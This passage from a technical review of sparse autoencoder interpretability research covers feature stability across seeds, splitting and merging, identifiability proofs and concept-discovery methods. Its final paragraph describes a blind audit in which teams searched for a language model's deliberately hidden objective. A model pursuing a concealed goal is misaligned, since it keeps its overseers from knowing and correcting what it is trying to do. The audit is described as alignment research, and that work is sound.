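This is a problem for using SAEs for safety, because if a dangerous property is rare, its feature is among the least likely to reappear in a second run.

Training runs can disagree even when each one finds nearly the right features. In a test with artificial data, Song and colleagues gave each SAE 160 entries for 80 true directions. The dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true directions but only 0.77 to one another, because each run used its spare entries differently. Agreement between runs doesn't prove that the features are right either. Principal component analysis gives the same components every time for the same data, yet one of the components that Härkönen and colleagues found in StyleGAN2 mixed head rotation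 with gender.

### Splitting and merging

Changing the size of a dictionary changes its features more systematically than changing the seed does. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, that split in a larger dictionary into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. If larger dictionaries only split features, the features in a small dictionary would be coarse versions of those in a large one. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether splitting is the only change.

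In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask et al. trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 entries, and moved entries from larger SAEs into smaller ones, which they call *stitching*. If the smaller SAE then reconstructs the activations better, the new entry added information that SAE lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the entry duplicates something the smaller SAE already contains, and can replace the old entries instead of being added to them. Entries with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every entry in the smaller SAE tended to improve the reconstruction, so the smaller SAEs had missed some features altogether.

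Some entries in the larger SAEs resembled several entries in a smaller one, which suggested that features had merged. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of objects that come in three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary with six entries can have one for each colour and each shape, and describe a blue square with two active entries. A larger dictionary with nine entries can have one for each combination, so it needs only one active entry to describe the same square.

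The sparsity penalty favours the nine combinations. If "blue" has the direction (1, 0) and "square" the direction (0, 1), the activation for a blue square is (1, 1). Separate entries each have an activity of 1, so the penalty is proportional to 2. A combined entry with the direction (0.71, 0.71) reconstructs the same activation with an activity of 1.41. This lowers the penalty by 29 percent, even though colour and shape vary independently and the combined entry adds no information. The penalty can therefore make an SAE merge features that were already separate, although it also helps the SAE separate overlapping ones.

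Leask and colleagues looked for merged features in real dictionaries by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE rewrote an entry for Einstein as a combination of directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. They concluded that SAEs don't find a unique, complete list of indivisible features, and recommended choosing the dictionary size to suit the task. For example, someone studying how a model recalls facts about physicists may prefer one entry for Einstein, while someone studying nationality may prefer the parts.

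### The same dictionary, different codes

Song and colleagues proved that two SAEs have the same dictionary, apart from order and scale, if three conditions hold. Both SAEs must reconstruct the data perfectly with *k* active entries at a time, the data must include enough combinations of features, and both dictionaries must meet the *spark condition*, which means that two different codes with at most *k* active entries never produce the same activation.

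For a dictionary of *d* entries with *k* active at a time, the proof uses *k* × C(*d*, *k*)² codes, where C(*d*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* entries from *d*. For 16 entries with 3 active, this gives 940,800. Much less data can be enough in practice. With 50,000 artificial data points, top-k SAEs matched the 16 true directions with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for ReLU SAEs. But for a modest dictionary of 4,096 entries with 40 active, the formula gives a number with 195 digits, so the theorem can't guarantee anything about a real training set.

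In May 2026, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that even a perfectly stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes. A small version of their counterexample has four directions in a plane:

*d*₁ = (1, 0), *d*₂ = (0, 1), *d*₃ = (0.89, 0.45), *d*₄ = (0.45, 0.89).

The activation (1, 1) equals both *d*₁ + *d*₂ and 0.75*d*₃ + 0.75*d*₄. Both codes are exact and have two active entries, so they score equally under the training objective of a top-k SAE with *k* = 2. Two SAEs with this dictionary could therefore assign entirely different features to the same token. The dictionary violates the spark condition, which is impractical to check for a large dictionary because there are too many combinations.

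Nelson and colleagues measured the problem on Pythia-160M. They matched two dictionaries, then divided the number of entries active in both runs by the number active in at least one. Top-k SAEs had an average dictionary similarity of 0.81, but the overlap of their active entries was 0.40. With 40 active entries per token, the two runs had about 23 in common.

They proposed three changes:

- **Negative values.** A top-k SAE allows only positive activity, so its dictionary often contains both a direction and its opposite. If activity can be negative, one entry can do the work of both.
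- **An overlap penalty.** Training penalises similar directions among entries that are likely to be active together, such as *d*₁ and *d*₃ in the example.
- **A multi-step encoder.** The encoder feeds its code back in and revises it five times, because a single linear step often can't find the best combination of entries.

The table shows how much the active entries overlap as these changes accumulate. DINOv2 is an image network, and the artificial data come from 4,096 known directions in 768 dimensions.

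| SAE | Artificial data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| With negative values | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| With overlap penalty as well | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| With multi-step encoder as well | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

On the artificial data, every change helped. On real activations, the multi-step encoder gave the lowest reconstruction error but also the least stable codes, which Nelson and colleagues attribute mainly to difficulties in training. In a separate test with known concepts on Pythia-160M, probes on all four versions were about 91 percent accurate, so more stable codes didn't make known concepts easier to detect.

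Nelson and colleagues also proved that two SAEs will have nearly the same dictionaries and codes if their reconstruction errors are small enough, entries that occur together don't overlap too much, and the data are varied enough. When they formalised the proof in Lean, a program that checks mathematics, they found that their original assumption about variety was too weak. The corrected version requires that, for each combination of active entries, the values of those entries vary in every direction.

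### Why activations might contain the true factors

Agreement between SAEs doesn't explain why a network's activations should contain the factors behind its data. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) propose that training a classifier recovers the true factors up to a linear mixture, which sparsity then undoes. They add a third step, scoring the result for interpretability, because nobody can compare it directly with the true factors.

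In one illustration, an image network received three pictures, one of an elephant, one of a pink ball, and one of an elephant with a pink ball. The activations for the first two pictures added up to approximately those for the third, although adding the pixels would only produce a double exposure. We would expect this if the network represents its factors linearly.

For the first step, Klindt and colleagues rely on a theorem by Reizinger and colleagues (2024). It shows that, under its assumptions about the data, a classifier with the lowest possible loss represents the factors linearly. For the second, they use *compressed sensing*, the mathematics of recovering a long list of mostly zero values from a few measurements. If at most *K* of *N* features are active, recovery is usually possible when the number of dimensions *M* exceeds a constant times

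*K* log(*N*/*K*).

With 300 active features out of 34 million, roughly the scale of the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, this expression is about 3,500. So millions of features could fit into thousands of dimensions, depending on the unknown constant. However, the guarantee assumes we already know the features' directions and can search for the best sparse code. An SAE has to learn the directions, and its simple encoder provably can't always find the best code.

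The two steps also don't quite fit together. Reizinger and colleagues assumed as many dimensions as factors, but superposition means having fewer dimensions than features. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, published in October 2026, addressed this gap. Their recovery theorem makes these assumptions:

1. Each input determines all its factors.
2. The log-probabilities of the labels depend linearly on the factors, apart from a term that makes the probabilities add up to 1.
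3. Training reaches the lowest possible loss.
4. The labels depend on the factors through no more independent mixtures than the network has dimensions.
5. Only a few factors are active in each input, and no two such sparse combinations give the same mixtures.

The fourth assumption allows more factors than dimensions, as in the earlier example of three features stored in two numbers, along directions 120 degrees apart. If the labels depend on the three factors only through those two numbers, a two-dimensional network can learn them. If only one factor is active at a time, the position of the point shows which one. But if the labels depend on three independent mixtures of the factors, two dimensions aren't enough, and Zhou and Klindt proved that the best representation is then usually nonlinear.

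They confirmed this threshold with artificial data whose labels depended on eight mixtures. With fewer than eight dimensions, a nonlinear encoder had a lower loss than a linear one, but with eight or more, both did almost perfectly. In a separate experiment, a method that learned the directions without labels recovered the factors with a mean correlation of about 0.86 when only one was active at a time, and did notably worse when more were active.

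It is unclear whether language models meet the fourth assumption, because their labels are the next tokens and nobody knows how many mixtures of the true factors those depend on. A model that needs more mixtures than it has dimensions would have to distort them, and a linear dictionary could not undo the distortion. Zhou and Klindt also raise a more basic problem, which is that real data may not come from a list of sparse factors.

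Even a correct linear representation can lose information about which properties belong to the same object. Klindt and colleagues note that the directions for "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square" have the same sum for a blue triangle with a red square as for a red triangle with a blue square. A network that distinguishes the two scenes must represent more than this sum. An SAE entry for "blue square" might therefore reflect a real feature of the network rather than a by-product of the sparsity penalty.

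If the theory is right, different networks trained on similar data should find some of the same factors, and the neurons that represent those factors most cleanly should have the closest counterparts in the other networks. Zhou and Klindt found this relation in all twelve comparisons between four image networks, and a weaker one in language models. In recordings from the visual cortex of two macaques, the correlations were also positive (0.16 and 0.14) but not statistically significant.

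### The design determines which concepts an SAE can find

The recovery theory treats each factor as a single number that the network stores along a direction. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) studied concepts that don't fit this description. An entry of a ReLU SAE is active on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose a model stores sentiment as −1 for negative, 0 for neutral and 1 for positive. An entry can pick out the positive texts or the negative ones, but no single threshold picks out the neutral texts between them.

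A top-k SAE keeps only the k largest entries active for each token. Whether one entry is active therefore depends on the others, which makes the boundaries more flexible. But every token gets the same number of active entries, whether its concept is simple or complicated. Hindupur and colleagues therefore designed SpaDE, the distance-based SAE that Mueller and colleagues included in their tests. Each SpaDE entry responds to activations near a learned point, such as 0 in the sentiment example. The number of active entries can vary.

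To test these differences, the researchers used clusters of artificial data as concepts. For each cluster, they calculated the best entry's *F*₁ score, which is 1 if the entry is active on every example of the concept and on nothing else. ReLU SAEs reached 1 for a cluster that a flat boundary could separate, but never exceeded about 0.5 for one that it could not. SpaDE reached 1 for both.

A second test used clusters that varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 or 126 dimensions. A top-k SAE explained 80 percent of a cluster's variance only when *k* was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. A *k* that suits a simple concept can therefore be too small for a complicated one, and raising it to fit the complicated one makes the SAE use more entries than the simple one needs.

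These results make it less safe to infer that an SAE will find the factors just because they are there. A sparse combination of directions can still approximate a complicated concept, but may spread it over many entries. Training the same design with another seed may not reveal the problem, because both runs have the same built-in limits. Hindupur and colleagues compare this with the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues.

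SpaDE is limited by its assumption that distance separates concepts, and it can divide a concept into overly specific cases. The experiments also used mutually exclusive concepts, whereas a sentence can be positive, scientific and in the past tense at once.

Another response is to aim for a less detailed answer. In *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) studied which groups of factors can still be recovered without assuming linearity or using extra information. Suppose that hair colour affects only the pixels of the hair, glasses affect only those around the eyes, and lighting affects both. Their theorem separates all three factors from one another. Factors that affect exactly the same pixels, such as the hue and brightness of the hair, may remain mixed. The proof requires the process that produces the data to be smooth and to lose no information about the factors,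 so it doesn't cover a network with more features than dimensions.

### Differences between paired activations

Researchers can also add information without naming any concepts. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, designed the sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs) from Mueller and colleagues' tests for this purpose, training them on differences between activations. If two sentences have the same topic but differ in tense and sentiment, the topic's contribution cancels, leaving approximately

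*v*_tense + *v*_sentiment.

Other pairs might differ in sentiment and formality, or in tense alone. The SAE has to represent every difference with a few directions, and nobody has to record which concepts changed. A direction that mixed tense with sentiment would fit some pairs well, but would need corrections whenever only one of them changed.

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues also show why recovering concepts up to a linear mixture isn't enough for steering. Suppose the learned vector for sentiment is *v*_sentiment + 0.5*v*_tense. Adding it to an activation changes the sentiment by one unit and the tense by half a unit. In general, each learned vector could change every concept. Pairs that differ in a single concept could be used to undo the mixture, but someone would have to find such pairs for each concept. Their method aims to recover the separate vectors, apart from order and scale, from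 pairs in which several concepts change at once.

This guarantee applies to an ideal case. In Mueller and colleagues' tests, steering one concept with an SSAE still changed the others. The choice of pairs also limits what the method can find, because it can't separate two concepts that change together in every pair.

### Concepts that change the model's answer

Goyal, Daumé and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, start from a model's behaviour. In their example, a language model reads a short biography and judges whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It usually answers yes for lawyers and doctors and no for painters and teachers. For occupations with medium incomes, such as accountant, it is more likely to answer yes for men than for women. These four kinds of behaviour depend on two concepts, occupation and gender.

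The method assumes that for some pairs of behaviours, changing a single concept is enough to turn one into the other, and that each concept plays this role for at least one pair. Among people with medium incomes, for example, changing the gender alone changes the answer. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Group the inputs by the model's behaviour, here by its probability of answering yes.
2. Reduce the activations to a few numbers, two in this case, from which a simple classifier can predict the group.
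3. For each pair of groups, propose a change to just one of the numbers, and require that this change connect some example in one group to an example in the other.
4. Make sure that the proposed changes together use all the numbers.

A code that stored occupation plus gender in one number and occupation minus gender in the other would fail the third step, because changing only the gender would change both numbers. Goyal and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the method recovers the concepts but not their order or scale.

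For a test with known answers, the researchers computed Llama-3.1-8B's activations on real biographies but simulated the yes-or-no behaviour to depend only on occupation and gender. Their method reached a DCI disentanglement score of 0.86. Training the two numbers only to reconstruct the activations and predict the behaviour gave 0.05. They also tried ready-made SAEs on every layer of the model. In the best layer, the two SAE features most useful for predicting the behaviour scored 0.49. Even when they used the true labels to choose the best feature for each concept, the highest score was 0.76.

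The comparison favours the new method, as Goyal and colleagues partly acknowledge, because it trains on the behaviour in question while the SAEs are general-purpose. It also used the correct number of concepts. Still, for a question about one behaviour, the new method avoids searching 32,000 features for the two relevant ones.

They then studied a real behaviour, Llama's refusal to answer some requests. They gave the method only three groups of prompts, with a high, medium or low probability of refusal. They then plotted prompts that were harmful, harmless or only seemed harmful, and interpreted one learned number as harmfulness and the other as topic. Nobody knew the true concepts here, so the interpretation rests on the plot, and the assumption that changing one concept can be enough remains unverified.

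### Searching for something unknown

Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that most of the disappointing results for SAEs come from using them on the wrong kind of task. Someone has to name a concept before it can be detected or steered, whereas a discovery task produces the concept as its output. For example, an auditor may want to know which properties of an application bias a model's decision, or a medical researcher may want to know which properties of a patient's records predict an illness. Peng and colleagues find that the positive results they survey come from discovery tasks.

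An unstable dictionary can be good enough for discovery. Suppose an SAE trained on medical notes has an entry that predicts which patients return to hospital, and the entry seems to respond to mentions of living alone. Researchers can label new notes for living alone and check whether the label predicts a return. If it does, the finding is valid even if no other seed produces the same entry. But because about 35 percent of entries appear in only one of nine dictionaries, failing to find an entry in one of them is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the concept.

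*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, proposes three checks on whether a feature affects the model as its name suggests: whether switching the feature off removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone produces the expected behaviour, and whether it affects anything else. If the concept survives when the feature is off, other features may represent it too, as one would expect after splitting. The review also recommends reporting how stable features are across seeds and treating them as one approximate way to divide up the activations, since other ways may work equally well.

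The argument for using SAEs for discovery doesn't show that they are better at it than simpler tools. Kantamneni and colleagues found no clear advantage from SAEs in finding misleading correlations and bad labels in data sets, which is also a discovery task. A fair comparison needs an answer that the organisers know and hide from the searchers.

A *blind audit* checks investigators' findings against an answer that only the organisers know. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had teams look for a language model's hidden objective. Such an audit tests a team and all its methods together, so before crediting an SAE with a discovery, one also has to ask whether the team could have made it by questioning the model. The organisers can also tell if a team has missed the objective, which isn't possible in an ordinary search for unknown features.
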